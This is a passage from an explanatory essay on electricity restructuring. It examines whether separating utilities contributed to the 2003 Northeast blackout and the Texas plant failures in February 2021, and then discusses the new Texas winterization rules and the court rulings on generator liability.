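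But plant owners elsewhere had commitments that removed most of this motive. *Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition* (Bushnell, Mansur and Saravia, 2008) compared California with New England and with PJM, the market that covered much of the mid-Atlantic region. In PJM, many utilities had kept both their plants and their retail customers. In New England, utilities had sold most of their plants, but long-term contracts tied much of the output to retail customers. Large generators in both regions had therefore promised much of their power at prices set in advance.

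Bushnell and colleagues simulated a lower and an upper limit for prices in each region. The lower limit assumed that no company used its market power, and the upper limit assumed that each large company chose its output to maximize its profit. When they removed the commitments in PJM and New England, so that generators there were as free as California's, the simulated prices were far above the real ones.

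This is a simulation, and the regions differed in other ways, such as PJM's capacity payments. But New England had separated ownership much as California had, and contracts still restrained its generators. Duke's conduct in California fits this explanation. The city-owned utility in Los Angeles, which kept its plants and customers and stayed out of the new market, avoided the rolling blackouts. It had both common ownership and a duty to supply, so its success doesn't show which mattered.

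California's missing element was therefore a long-term commitment to supply power at a set price. Common ownership can provide that commitment, but not reliably. In an early draft of their study of US restructuring, MacKay and Mercadal found that purchases between affiliated companies seemed to be raising prices.

A contract also has to commit someone to deliver a fixed amount of power. AES had signed over the use of its California plants to another company, Williams, yet the plants produced far below capacity in the high-priced hours. Joskow and Kahn explain that the contract worked like a lease. Williams could decide how much to produce and profit from high prices, and neither company had to deliver a fixed amount.

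The state began negotiating contracts on the utilities' behalf in 2001, when sellers could use extreme short-term prices to justify charging more. FERC's staff estimated that short-term prices at three times a reasonable level would make a two-year contract about 50 percent more expensive. The same protection would have cost the utilities far less in 1998 or 1999, but state rules kept them from buying it.

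## Did restructuring cause the 2003 Northeast blackout?

On August 14, 2003, a power failure that began near Cleveland, Ohio, spread across eight US states and Ontario. About 50 million people lost power, and some parts of the United States went without it for four days. Critics blamed restructuring, which had increased long-distance power trading and given a new coordinator the job of monitoring Ohio's grid. Official investigators mainly blamed FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility that still owned power plants, high-voltage lines and local wires.

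### The afternoon of August 14

The day after the blackout, the US and Canadian governments set up a joint inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. Its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) contains a minute-by-minute account.

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was responsible for watching the regional grid and warning utilities of danger. It relied on a state estimator, a program that turns meter readings into a consistent picture of the grid. A second program used that picture to test what would happen if a line or plant failed. At 12:15 the estimator stopped producing usable results because its data showed a disconnected line in Indiana as working. An analyst fixed the error by about 13:00, but forgot to turn the automatic updates back on and went to lunch. Staff discovered the mistake at about 14:40. By then a line in southern Ohio had also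 disconnected, and the estimator failed again because MISO had no automatic data on that line. It was 16:04 before both programs were running normally.

At 13:31 FirstEnergy lost Eastlake 5, a 597-megawatt (MW) generating unit near Cleveland. Shortly after 14:14 the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room failed. Operators rely on alarms to learn that a line has disconnected, but for more than an hour nobody there realized that the alarms had stopped. The company's computer staff worked on failed servers from 14:54, but investigators found no sign that they told the operators.

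Three 345-kilovolt (kV) lines that carried power toward Cleveland then failed.

| Time | Line | Load as a share of the line's emergency limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% |

Power lines sag as they heat up. All three lines were within their limits, but each sagged into a tree that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. As each line failed, its power moved onto the remaining lines.

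People outside FirstEnergy's control room noticed signs of trouble. American Electric Power (AEP), the utility to the south, phoned at 14:32 to say that the Star–South Canton line had briefly disconnected, and phoned again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm and dismissed the reports. Staff at Perry, FirstEnergy's own nuclear plant, called repeatedly about voltage swings.

From 15:39 the smaller 138 kV lines around Akron and Cleveland began to overload, sag and disconnect. At 16:05:57 the Sammis–Star line failed, closing the last 345 kV route into northern Ohio from the southeast. The Task Force calculated that shedding 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before then would have prevented the wider blackout. That was more than a fifth of the area's demand, but only about a fortieth of the 61,800 MW that the blackout cut off. Alison Silverstein, an adviser at FERC, told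 reporters that the blackout would then have been "a local Ohio problem", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. But the Task Force says elsewhere that even a large cut in load might have come too late after 15:46.

FirstEnergy's operators had the authority and the duty to shed load, but they didn't understand they needed to. The company had no automatic system that would have done it.

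The rest of the cascade took seven minutes. Protective relays disconnect a line when current is high and voltage is low, which usually means a short circuit. A badly overloaded line can produce the same readings, so relays disconnected undamaged lines across Ohio and Michigan. Power then surged around Lake Erie through New York and Ontario, overloading lines there too. In all, 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down by 16:13.

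### Causes and broken standards

The Task Force sorted the causes into four groups:

- FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council did not understand how close the Cleveland area was to a collapse in voltage.
- FirstEnergy's operators did not know the condition of their own grid.
- FirstEnergy did not control the trees along its lines.
- MISO and PJM, the neighboring coordinator, did not provide effective help as the trouble developed.

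It also listed seven violations of NERC's reliability standards. FirstEnergy committed four of them. It did not make the grid safe again within 30 minutes of losing the first line, did not warn its neighbors, did not use its software to test for further failures, and had inadequate monitoring equipment. MISO committed two, by failing to warn other coordinators and by using out-of-date information to watch the grid. MISO and PJM shared the seventh because they had no agreed procedure for dangers near their common boundary.

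None of the seven violations involved tree trimming, because NERC had no standard for it. NERC also could not punish violations until Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, published three months after the Task Force's report, used a stricter test. Its investigators counted a failure as a cause only if the blackout would not have happened without it. They still counted the failed alarms, the untrimmed trees and the coordinators' mistakes, but moved the low voltages around Cleveland to a list of other deficiencies because the voltages, though dangerous, did not start the blackout.

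### The Task Force on restructuring

The Task Force's investigators traced power trades across the Midwest, simulated the resulting flows, and concluded that they were "neither a cause nor a contributing factor" in the blackout. Some commentators had argued that these trades overloaded Ohio's lines. Just before the first line failed, power passing through for other companies made up 10 percent of the load on lines in the Cleveland–Akron area, with the highest share, 18 percent, on Star–South Canton. The rest was for FirstEnergy's customers or its own trades. The investigators also simulated more than 800 possible failures and found that the grid could have survived any one of them at 15:05.

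Another complaint was that independent power plants had no financial reason to supply more reactive power, which sustains the magnetic fields in motors and power lines and supports voltage. Reactive power doesn't travel far, so it has to come from nearby. To supply more of it, a plant may have to produce less ordinary power, which may be all it is paid for. The Task Force called this complaint "misplaced" because contracts determine what each plant must supply and grid operators are responsible for arranging enough. Still, it wanted FirstEnergy to confirm that every independent plant in its area had such a contract.

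The Task Force was much less definite on the broader question. It thought growing trade on a grid with little new investment was probably putting more stress on equipment and operators. In a table of changing conditions, it described utilities as "less willing to make investments in transmission reliability that do not increase revenues". But it had not been able to study these issues thoroughly, and it recommended that the two governments commission an independent study of restructuring, competition and reliability. It maintained that if companies had followed the existing rules, the blackout would not have happened or would have stayed within FirstEnergy's area.

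The inquiry therefore cleared power trading of starting the blackout. It did not investigate whether restructuring had made FirstEnergy's failures more likely.

### The case that restructuring contributed

The best evidence that restructuring contributed to the blackout concerns the new coordinators. In New York and New England, the system operators ran the grid directly, but MISO oversaw 37 control areas, each with its own operators, and had less authority over them than PJM had over its members. FirstEnergy had not signed MISO's agreement with transmission owners, and MISO considered its own state estimator unfinished. FERC had approved the division of territory between MISO and PJM after NERC gave a provisional assurance that the arrangement would be reliable.

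These weaknesses affected the response on the day of the blackout. According to NERC, accurate data would have let MISO see the danger to FirstEnergy's lines as early as 15:10, almost an hour before the cascade. The boundary between MISO and PJM ran between FirstEnergy and AEP, which each owned part of the Star–South Canton line. At 15:35, AEP noticed that this line was overloaded and asked PJM to arrange cuts in power trades. Neither AEP nor PJM realized that Hanna–Juniper had already failed, or that cutting trades would barely help because most of the power was for FirstEnergy's own customers. The Task Force later recommended that FERC not approve new system operators until they had the necessary tools.

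Cost pressure is a second possibility. FirstEnergy was supposed to clear its lines every five years, but investigators found that a tree recently removed from the middle of the Star–South Canton right-of-way was fourteen years old. At least 20 trees were growing in the right-of-way where the Hanna–Juniper line failed. In 1999 FirstEnergy also lowered the minimum voltage it allowed around Cleveland. Its limit in 2003 was 90 percent of the normal level, while AEP and PJM used 95 percent. A company that allows lower voltage can postpone buying equipment to support it. Both the overdue tree clearing and the lower voltage limit are consistent with a company trying to save money.

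The third argument is about trade. Electricity Forum's *In Big Blackout, Hindsight Is Not 20/20* (2004), a reprinted news article, describes how some electricity experts considered the inquiry thorough and balanced, while others thought that FERC, which oversaw the inquiry's report, had played down the effects of deregulation. FERC had promoted competition for years, its chairman sat on the Task Force, and Silverstein drafted much of the report.

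Robert Blohm, an electricity consultant, pointed to an arithmetic error in the Task Force's report. When the Northeast broke away from the rest of the eastern grid, plants on the surviving side had a surplus of power, and the frequency there rose. The size of the rise indicates how much power had been flowing into the area that went dark. By the Task Force's own rule, a surplus of about 3,200 MW raises the frequency by 0.1 cycles per second. The report gave a surplus far too small to cause the frequency rise it recorded. If the frequency was right, the report understated how much power was moving over long distances.

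Investigators acknowledged to reporters that they had focused on how the blackout began and had not fully explained how it spread. Gerry Cauley, NERC's director of standards, defended this choice, saying the failures in Ohio were easy to prevent. Jack Casazza, a transmission expert, wanted to know what would have happened if relays had tolerated more disruption. He thought the Midwest might have kept its power, but also that the whole East Coast might have lost it.

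Debate over deregulation's role continued after the inquiry ended. *Experts Assess Deregulation as Factor in '03 Blackout* (Wald, 2005) reported on the two governments' first public technical meeting on the question, where participants said the industry needed further changes to reduce blackouts as utilities split into separate companies.

### Testing the case

FirstEnergy was not a separated company in the most relevant sense, because in 2003 it owned Perry, Eastlake and other power plants, the three lines that hit trees, and seven local utilities, and it ran the control room. A separate owner of lines might neglect them because the outages would affect other companies' customers, but FirstEnergy's own customers in Akron were among the first to lose power. The worst communication failures were also inside the company, between its computer staff and its operators, and between its nuclear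 plant and its control room.

MISO's failure is a fairer criticism of restructuring, but MISO was an additional safeguard. FirstEnergy's operators were still mainly responsible for their own area, as they would have been without MISO. The older system of oversight failed too. The regional council, founded in 1967, let its member utilities judge one another's practices and never independently checked FirstEnergy's voltage limits.

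The evidence on trees does not show a decline after restructuring. The inquiry's inspection notes and outage records for these lines cover only 2001 to 2003, too short a period to compare with the years before the reforms. The fourteen-year-old tree began growing in about 1989, so a crew on a five-year cycle should have reached it by about 1994, two years before FERC opened the transmission lines to competitors. A consultant's study for the Task Force found that FirstEnergy's trimming was about average for the industry, but that the industry's usual practice was inadequate. The lower voltage limit is more suspicious because it came during the reforms. But FirstEnergy had only recently taken over from two older utilities, and AEP kept its stricter limit through the same years.

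Earlier blackouts are a further test, because all of those in the table happened before any US state had separated its utilities.

| Blackout | People affected | Power lost | How it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast, November 1965 | 30 million | Over 20,000 MW | A relay disconnected a line in Ontario at a setting that operators did not know about |
| New York City, July 1977 | 9 million | 6,000 MW | Lightning disabled several lines, and another sagged into a tree |
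| Western North America, July 1996 | 2 million | 11,850 MW | A line in Idaho sagged into a tree, and a relay wrongly disconnected a second line |
| Western North America, August 1996 | 7.5 million | Over 28,000 MW | Three lines sagged into trees, and operators did not realize that the grid was insecure |

The 1996 blackouts most closely resemble the 2003 blackout. In August 1996, operators were unaware of the danger for about an hour after the first two lines failed, much as FirstEnergy's operators were in 2003. The day after the July 1996 blackout, similar trouble began in Idaho, but an operator contained it by shedding load by hand. The 1965 blackout is less similar because it involved no trees and the first five lines failed within seconds. NERC found several causes that recurred across the large blackouts, including poor training and operators' inability to see what was happening on the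 grid. *Electrical Blackouts* (2004), a Carnegie Mellon publication, reported that large blackouts had not become significantly rarer since 1965.

Long-distance trade also began before separation. The western grid was carrying heavy flows of cheap hydroelectric power from Canada and the Northwest to the Southwest when it failed in August 1996. Such flows did not bring down the first lines in 2003, but the Task Force accepted that they influenced where and how fast the failure spread. Blohm's criticism is therefore most relevant to the size of the blackout, which trade may have increased, though nobody established by how much.

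### What one blackout can show

NERC's test for a cause could not have settled whether restructuring caused the blackout. If pressure to cut costs had led FirstEnergy to neglect tree trimming, investigators would still have listed the trees as the cause, even if they had known about the pressure. It can be true both that obeying the rules would have prevented the blackout and that restructuring made companies less likely to obey them.

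The blackout shows that common ownership isn't enough to make a utility maintain its lines. One reason may be that FirstEnergy bore only part of the damage. Demand in the area it controlled in Ohio was 12,165 MW that afternoon, so at least four-fifths of the power lost in the blackout was lost outside that area. The events in Ohio don't show whether a separate transmission company would have maintained the lines better.

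One blackout cannot show whether restructuring made blackouts more frequent. Many researchers think occasional cascading failures may be inherent in such a complex grid, according to *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (2008). If so, a large one could have happened in these years under any form of ownership. To find an effect, researchers would need a difference-in-differences study of maintenance and outages at many utilities.

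## Why did Texas power plants fail in February 2021?

In February 2021 Winter Storm Uri kept parts of Texas below freezing for more than six days. Power plants froze or ran out of fuel, more than 4.5 million people lost power, and at least 210 people died, most of them from causes linked to the outages. Texas had separated most of its power plants from its wires companies by 2002, and it relied on market prices to make the plants' owners prepare for bad weather. The storm therefore tested the prediction that merchant plants would do badly in a rare event, and worse than regulated plants in the same weather.

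### What failed

FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) is the official account of the storm in Texas and neighboring states. Between February 8 and 20, 1,045 generating units had a total of 4,124 outages, reductions in output or failed starts. Of these units, 58 percent burned natural gas and 27 percent were wind farms.

The worst failures were in the area run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the ISO that handles about 90 percent of the state's demand. Demand set a winter record of 69,871 megawatts (MW) on the evening of February 14. Plants failed rapidly around midnight, and the grid's frequency began to fall. ERCOT ordered the first load shedding at 1:20 a.m. Soon afterwards, the frequency was so low that relays would have disconnected another 17,000 MW of plants if it had not recovered within nine minutes. That could have blacked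 out the whole Texas grid, but operators cut off enough customers to raise the frequency in time.

By 7 p.m. on February 15, ERCOT was shedding 20,000 MW, and it continued to shed load for almost three days. FERC and NERC call this the largest controlled load shedding in US history. For more than two of those days, an average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity was unavailable, equal to nearly half the record winter demand.

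Local utilities were supposed to rotate the cuts so that nobody went without power for long. But they had to keep at least a quarter of their load in reserve for automatic emergency shedding and avoid cutting lines that served hospitals and police stations. Too few lines remained to rotate the cuts, so some customers had no power for up to four days.

Texas appeared to have enough power plants. *The Texas Deep Freeze of February 2021* (Hartley, Medlock and Hung) puts its winter reserve margin at 43 percent of expected demand. According to Lo Prete and Blumsack (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability of bulk power systems*, ERCOT's most extreme forecast for that winter assumed a peak of 67,208 MW, but demand would have reached about 76,800 MW without load shedding. Forced outages at coal, gas and nuclear plants were more than two and a half times what ERCOT had assumed. ERCOT's planners had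 also treated very high demand and very low output as separate scenarios, although the same cold front caused both.

Freezing caused 44 percent of the outages across the region, and fuel problems, mostly with natural gas, caused 31 percent. Mechanical or electrical failures caused another 21 percent, and these also became more common as the temperature fell. Many of the parts that froze were small, such as valves, water lines and the narrow tubes that connect pressure instruments to the plant's pipes. FERC (2021) estimated that protecting four types of components could have reduced outages in the ERCOT region by 67 percent.

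Of the outages caused by freezing, 81 percent happened at temperatures above the unit's stated design temperature. For example, a unit designed to run at 10°F might have failed at 20°F. One reason may be that design temperatures often don't account for wind and freezing rain, which make equipment ice up sooner.

### How power cuts stopped the gas

Gas plants supply well over half of ERCOT's power at peak demand, and the gas system itself needs electricity. Gas wells also bring up water, which can freeze and block the flow. Gas production began to fall around February 7, a week before any load shedding, so the weather caused the first losses.

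Load shedding then made the power shortage worse. ERCOT told local utilities how much load to cut, and the utilities chose which lines to switch off. Some of those lines carried electricity to gas wells, processing plants and the compressors that push gas through pipelines. As gas deliveries fell, more power plants had to reduce output or shut down, so ERCOT needed further cuts.

Utilities exempt customers listed as "critical load" from power cuts, but most of the gas facilities that investigators surveyed were not on the list. The application form is two pages long, according to Hartley and colleagues. Foss, Wood and Perlman report in *The Texas Freeze Out* that Oncor, the state's largest wires company, had listed 35 gas facilities before the storm and added 168 afterwards.

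The loop made the crisis worse, but it was probably not the main cause. FERC attributes 43 percent of the decline in gas production to freezing temperatures and weather, and 21.5 percent to power losses. Fallen power lines caused some of those losses, so load shedding accounts for less than 21.5 percent. At gas processing plants, power losses caused 15 percent of the decline on February 14, before load shedding began, and their share rose to 21 percent by February 17.

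Hartley and colleagues give power cuts more weight. They calculated that underground storage in Texas could have released up to 17.5 billion cubic feet of gas a day, more than enough to replace the 9.5 billion lost from wells. The three largest storage fields depend on electric compressors, so a loss of power could explain why the stored gas did not reach the plants. But Hartley and colleagues had no daily records of how much gas left storage. They also cite a survey, paid for by the gas industry, in which gas companies named power cuts as the main problem.

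Plant owners could have protected themselves with "firm" contracts, which guarantee a supply of gas or space in a pipeline. Many pipelines met all their firm commitments during the storm. But only 29 percent of the units that lost output for lack of fuel had firm contracts for both the gas and its delivery. Like winterization, a firm contract costs money every year and may pay off only once in a decade or more.

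The loop was a failure of coordination between gas and electricity companies, but these were already separate before restructuring, when integrated utilities also bought gas from other companies. Separate state agencies still regulate the two industries, the Railroad Commission for gas and the Public Utility Commission for electricity. According to a statement to the Senate Energy Committee after the storm, the connection between gas and electricity had already been an issue in the Texas outages of 1989. Common ownership of plants and wires might have helped a little, because the company choosing which lines to cut would also have wanted fuel for its own plants.

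### Why owners had not prepared

Texas has an energy-only market, in which generators are paid for the electricity they sell but not for capacity, as former Texas regulator Barry Smitherman explains in the Federalist Society's *What Happened with the Texas Energy Grid*. Instead, the price rises automatically when power is scarce, so an owner whose plant keeps running through a shortage can make very large profits. In 2021 the price began to climb when spare capacity fell below 8,000 MW and reached its cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh) at 2,000 MW.

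This mechanism nearly failed during the storm. On February 15 offers were around $1,200, even though ERCOT was cutting off power to millions of people. The Public Utility Commission pushed the price toward the cap, and ERCOT kept it at $9,000 until February 19. The Commission also suspended a rule that would have lowered the cap to $2,000 or fifty times the price of gas, whichever was higher, after generators had earned a certain amount. An owner deciding in 2015 whether to winterize could not have known that regulators would do this, and might have expected much less than $9,000 during a long freeze.

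No one required owners to prepare their plants for freezing weather. State regulators recommended winterization after the 1989 freeze, but compliance was voluntary and lapsed over time. Many of the plants that had failed in 1989 failed again in February 2011. Federal investigators then published detailed advice on protecting plants, but following it was also voluntary. The energy economist Ed Hirs notes that ERCOT's recommendations gave owners no way to recover the cost of winterization (Hirs (2022), in *A Decade of Deliberate Inaction*).

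After another freeze in 2018, investigators found that 35 units in ERCOT, or 8 percent of those surveyed, had no winterization plan. In 2021, 26 units, or 7 percent, had none. A written plan gave little protection. Only 78 units in the whole region lacked one, so most of the 1,045 units that failed must have had a plan.

Even so, winterization would have been a good investment on average, though a risky one, according to the estimates by Gruber and colleagues described earlier. Their weather record includes the 2021 storm, which owners could not have known about. Leaving it out lowered expected revenue by 17.6 percent, but winterizing 13 gigawatts of gas plants was still profitable, down from 15. The storm also had precedents. It was the second-longest freeze in 71 years, but those of 1951 and 1989 were colder, and severe freezes did not decline significantly over the period.

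The risk of losing money on winterization explains the choices of gas plant owners better than those of wind farm owners. Gruber and colleagues estimate that winterizing a wind farm would have cost about 5 percent of the original investment, far less than the owner could expect to earn from it. They conclude that even a fairly cautious owner should have paid for it, yet Texas wind farms were not winterized. Their owners may have believed that the equipment would work without it. Many plants failed at temperatures they were designed to withstand, which suggests that owners of other kinds of plants also believed their equipment would work.

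A gas plant protected from the cold could still have run out of fuel. To avoid this, the owner would have had to pay a gas company to protect its wells, or store gas at the plant.

An owner who did not prepare a plant for cold weather risked little more than minor fines and damage to the plant's equipment, although customers later sued. Gruber and colleagues calculate that the blackouts cost society about $87,000 for each MWh that customers did not receive. Wholesale prices were capped at $9,000 per MWh, which was very high by US standards but still gave owners only about a tenth of the benefit to society of keeping a plant running.

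### Plants in neighboring regions

If these incentives made merchant owners neglect winterization, utilities under cost-of-service regulation should have been better prepared. The same storm hit two regions where many utilities are still integrated: the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), whose grid runs from northern Texas to the Canadian border, and MISO South, which includes most of Louisiana and Arkansas.

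| Region | Average capacity unavailable | Units without a winterization plan | Largest load shedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 34,000 MW for two days | 7% | 20,000 MW |
| SPP | 20,000 MW for four days | 15% | 2,718 MW |
| MISO South | 14,500 MW for two days | 4% | 2,000 MW in several cuts to protect lines, and 700 MW for lack of power |

SPP is considerably smaller than ERCOT, so losing 20,000 MW was also a severe failure. Its units were about twice as likely as ERCOT's to have no winterization plan, and the number without one had grown from 40 after the 2018 freeze to 49. Fuel problems made more than half of the gas capacity that SPP had counted on for the winter unavailable at the worst point.

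Customers in these regions suffered much less because their grids could import power. SPP shed load for just over four hours in total. The cold had not reached the eastern part of the continent, and PJM and other neighbors sent up to 13,000 MW west into MISO, which passed some of it on to SPP. ERCOT could import little more than 1,000 MW through its few connections to other grids.

The comparison is rough because the totals for SPP and MISO South combine utilities' plants with merchant plants, including many wind farms, and because the weather differed from place to place. But nothing in the figures suggests that utilities with regulated returns had prepared their plants well. The main reason load shedding lasted almost three days in Texas instead of four hours was the state's limited ability to import power, which does not depend on who owns the plants.

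More connections to neighboring grids would have helped Texas, though perhaps not enough to prevent load shedding. Hirs estimates that the western grid had at most 7,000 MW to spare, while ERCOT was short about 40,000 MW. Hartley and colleagues add that ERCOT's existing connections were often unavailable during the storm because its neighbors were also short of power. If Texas had built more lines decades earlier, companies might have built more plants there to export power, and the freeze could have disabled those too.

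### Regulated plants inside Texas

A comparison within Texas avoids some of these differences because all the plants were on the same grid. When the state restructured, it let city-owned utilities and cooperatives keep generating power, running the wires and serving customers as single businesses. Foss and colleagues compared outages at 12 plant owners with about 60 percent of ERCOT's capacity, leaving out companies with only wind or solar power. The regulated owners generally did worse than the competitive ones, even excluding one utility that did especially badly.

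This comparison is usually called the Baker Institute study, after the Rice University research center where Foss works. The R Street Institute's *Surprise! Competitive generation outperformed regulated monopolies during the Texas winter storm* presented it as evidence for competition. The head of the firm that monitors ERCOT's market also told a federal conference that public utilities had much bigger problems than competitive generators.

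However, the evidence is thin, because it is one chart in a newsletter article, with no statistical test and no adjustment for the fuel, age or location of the plants. There are only 12 owners, so one or two well-run companies could change the result. Wood and Perlman, both former members of the Public Utility Commission, also helped design the market they were assessing.

More importantly, the regulated owners were city-owned utilities and cooperatives, which answer to a city council or their members and have no shareholders. The investor-owned utilities that Texas broke up earned a return on approved investment, so they might have been more willing to spend on winterization. The comparison shows that keeping plants and customers under one utility did not guarantee reliable plants, but it is weak evidence about how investor-owned utilities would have performed.

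Customers of the cooperatives were more satisfied with their utilities than customers of the three large private wires companies. Jones, Cross and Watson and their paper *Electric Cooperatives, the Lone Shining Utility Star* describe a March 2021 University of Houston survey of residents of the area that ERCOT serves. Among people who had lost power, 24 percent of cooperative customers rated their utility's overall performance negatively, compared with between 55 and 61 percent of customers at each of the private companies. About half of the cooperative customers thought their utility had shared out the power cuts fairly, compared with about a quarter of the private companies' customers.

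Jones and colleagues suggest that a company that runs both the wires and the retail business may respond better in a crisis, or that cooperative members may simply trust a utility they own. They say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. City-owned utilities also combine wires and retail, but their advantage in the survey was much smaller, which makes the first explanation less likely. The survey asked about local utilities and how they handled the cuts, so it does not conflict with the chart on outages. A cooperative could rotate cuts fairly even while its power plant was frozen.

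### The freeze of 1989

Texas still had integrated utilities under cost-of-service regulation in December 1989, when a freeze led to the first system-wide rotating outages in ERCOT's history. The freeze was colder than the one in 2021 but shorter. Many of the plants that failed belonged to companies that could have recovered the cost of winterization from customers with regulators' approval.

Integration therefore did not produce plants that could withstand a severe Texas freeze. It also did not ensure that companies learned from the experience, since the state's advice remained voluntary. Integration continued for more than a decade until the market opened in 2002, and nine years of competition followed before the 2011 freeze. It is unclear under which system owners let their precautions lapse, so the repeated failures in 2011 can't be blamed on either system alone.

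The comparison cannot show whether integrated utilities would have done better in 2021. By then the state had many more people and relied more on gas and wind, and gas companies had replaced some gas-powered equipment with electric equipment. The 2021 freeze was also longer and harder on the grid. When Gruber and colleagues applied 1989 weather to the 2021 power system, they got a shortage of 73 hours, compared with 106 hours for the 2021 storm.

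### Was the market design to blame?

Hirs argues that the energy-only market made the failure almost inevitable. He says that in eight of the ten years before the storm, the average wholesale price was too low for generators to earn a return on their capital, so they had no reason to invest more. His paper appeared on the website of Power for Tomorrow, a group that campaigns for regulated utilities. Energy Innovation's *Lessons from the Texas Big Freeze* also concludes that the market design failed to prepare the state.

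Low average prices are a good reason not to build a plant but a weaker reason not to winterize an existing one, because winterization makes money during a few hours of extreme prices. Hirs's argument works best for an old plant that may close before the next freeze, or for an owner who can't raise the money to winterize.

Texas lacked plants that could run in the cold. Critics of the energy-only market often recommend a capacity market, but Hartley and colleagues point out that any extra plants would probably have frozen too. Foss and colleagues add that losing a chance to sell at $9,000 per megawatt-hour was a stronger incentive than the penalties in most capacity markets. Hirs also doubts that capacity markets work.

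Lo Prete and Blumsack mainly blame poor planning and a failure to recognize how much the gas and power systems depended on each other. They do not consider the market design a major cause, but they accept that owners have too little reason to prepare for rare events, and that high prices and penalties only partly solve this problem. They conclude that a mandate may work better than leaving the choice to each owner.

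The most convincing reading of the evidence is that prices gave owners a real incentive to prepare, but the investment was risky and the reward was far smaller than the harm a blackout causes. Separating power plants from utilities made a winterization mandate more necessary, because a merchant owner cannot pass the cost on to captive customers. But regulators had not required integrated utilities to winterize either, and plants failed under both systems.

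### The new rules

The Texas Legislature ended the voluntary approach in June 2021 with Senate Bill 3. The law requires merchant generators, city-owned utilities and cooperatives to prepare their plants for weather emergencies and accept inspections. If a plant fails repeatedly, its owner must get an independent assessment, and the Public Utility Commission can order the owner to follow the assessment's recommendations.

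In October 2021 the Commission gave plant owners until December 1 to install wind breaks, repair insulation, train their staff, and deal with whatever had failed the previous winter. Owners also had to test their freeze protection every month from November to March. For several of these duties the rule required only "best efforts", and it did not set a temperature at which every plant had to run.

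The requirements for gas companies were narrower. State officials had to map the electricity supply chain, and a gas facility had to prepare for the cold only if it was on the map and directly served a gas-fired power plant. The law left some wells out, but NationofChange's *Two years after its historic deep freeze, Texas is increasingly vulnerable* (2023) overlooks this provision when it reports that the Legislature set no winterization requirements for gas producers. Under the law, gas facilities could also claim critical-load status only if they were ready to operate in a weather emergency.

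Federal rules changed more slowly. NERC's reliability standards also apply in Texas, and from April 2023 a revised standard required every plant owner to have a cold-weather plan. But FERC and NERC noted that an owner could comply without installing any particular protection. They recommended a stronger standard that would require owners to protect vulnerable parts and modify existing plants to run at a specified temperature. Owners would also have a chance to recover the cost.

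Texas regulators also cut the price cap from $9,000 to $5,000. For the hypothetical 500-megawatt plant, the lower cap reduces the expected gain from winterization from $22.5 million to $12.5 million a year if a freeze comes once in ten years, still well above the $4 million cost. If a freeze comes once in fifty years, the gain falls from $4.5 million to $2.5 million, and winterization no longer pays. The owner's decision now depends more on the mandate than on the price. In January 2023 the Commission also approved a system of performance credits, which would make electricity suppliers pay for plants that can run on demand.

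The first winter under the new rules was not a severe test, but gas production in Texas still fell significantly in the cold snaps of January and February 2022 because liquids froze at the wells. Hirs took the January freeze as a sign that serious problems remained, but thought eight months was too short to repair a decade of neglect. ERCOT got through a harder test, Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, without load shedding, though the cold was much briefer than in 2021.

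## Who is legally liable when a separated power company fails?

Making a company pay for the harm it causes gives it a reason to prevent that harm, even when market prices don't. Under the price cap of $5,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh), winterizing the hypothetical 500-megawatt plant against a once-in-fifty-years freeze costs the owner $4 million a year and brings in an expected $2.5 million. If the owner also had to pay customers the other $15,000 that each undelivered MWh costs them, the expected gain from winterizing would rise to $10 million a year, which is more than it costs.

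The owner also has to be able to pay. One freeze would produce $375 million in claims. If the owner could pay only $50 million before going bankrupt, winterization would save it just $1 million a year in expected damages and would lose money again.

Customers must also persuade a court that the company owed them a legal duty. Texas courts dismissed the claims against power plant owners largely because restructuring had left those owners with no legal relationship to the people who lost power.

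### The generators

*SCOTX Ends Winter Storm Uri Litigation Against Power Generators* (Curriden, 2026) reports that the families of people who died and more than 31,600 other Texans sued more than 220 energy companies. The plaintiffs argued that generators had a duty to supply the grid continuously, and accused them of failing to winterize their plants, secure fuel, train workers and file the forms that would have exempted their facilities from power cuts.

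In December 2023 the First Court of Appeals in Houston rejected that argument in *In re Luminant Generation Company*. The court first looked for an existing duty. Energy and the Law, a legal blog, explains that since restructuring, a wholesale generator can't own the wires that serve retail customers or make agreements with them. *Houston Appeals Court* (Curriden, 2023) quotes the court's conclusion that generators "can have no legal relationship with retail customers as a matter of law".

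The customers then asked the court to create a duty. Texas courts decide such requests by weighing the risk and foreseeability of harm against the usefulness of the defendant's activity and the burden of preventing the harm. *First Court of Appeals Dismisses Winter Storm Uri Claims*, a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods, reports that the court considered winter-storm blackouts foreseeable. But the court reasoned that ERCOT and the wires companies control electricity once it leaves the plant. According to TCJL, a group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, the court also warned that a duty of continuous supply would make power very expensive and discourage new plants. The court left the question to the Legislature, which had not created such a duty in 1999 or in its reforms of 2021 and 2023.

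Finally, the customers argued that generators had taken on the task of keeping their plants ready and had done it carelessly. The court replied that such a claim requires a careless act, and that failing to winterize is an omission.

The argument about control is weak for this storm because ERCOT can't deliver power that a frozen plant never produces. The argument about statutory separation is stronger. Before 2002, the company that owned the plant usually also held the customer's contract. A generator and a retailer can still have the same parent company, but the court treated them as separate legal entities.

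A retailer can demand compensation from a generator that fails to deliver if their contract provides for it. The Houston court found no authority for extending the generator's contractual duties to the retailer's customers. Companies can also waive much of their protection by contract. In a case argued in 2012, the Texas Supreme Court held that a gas plant's owner could sue its pipeline supplier over interruptions only for breach of contract. The owner had waived claims for consequential losses.

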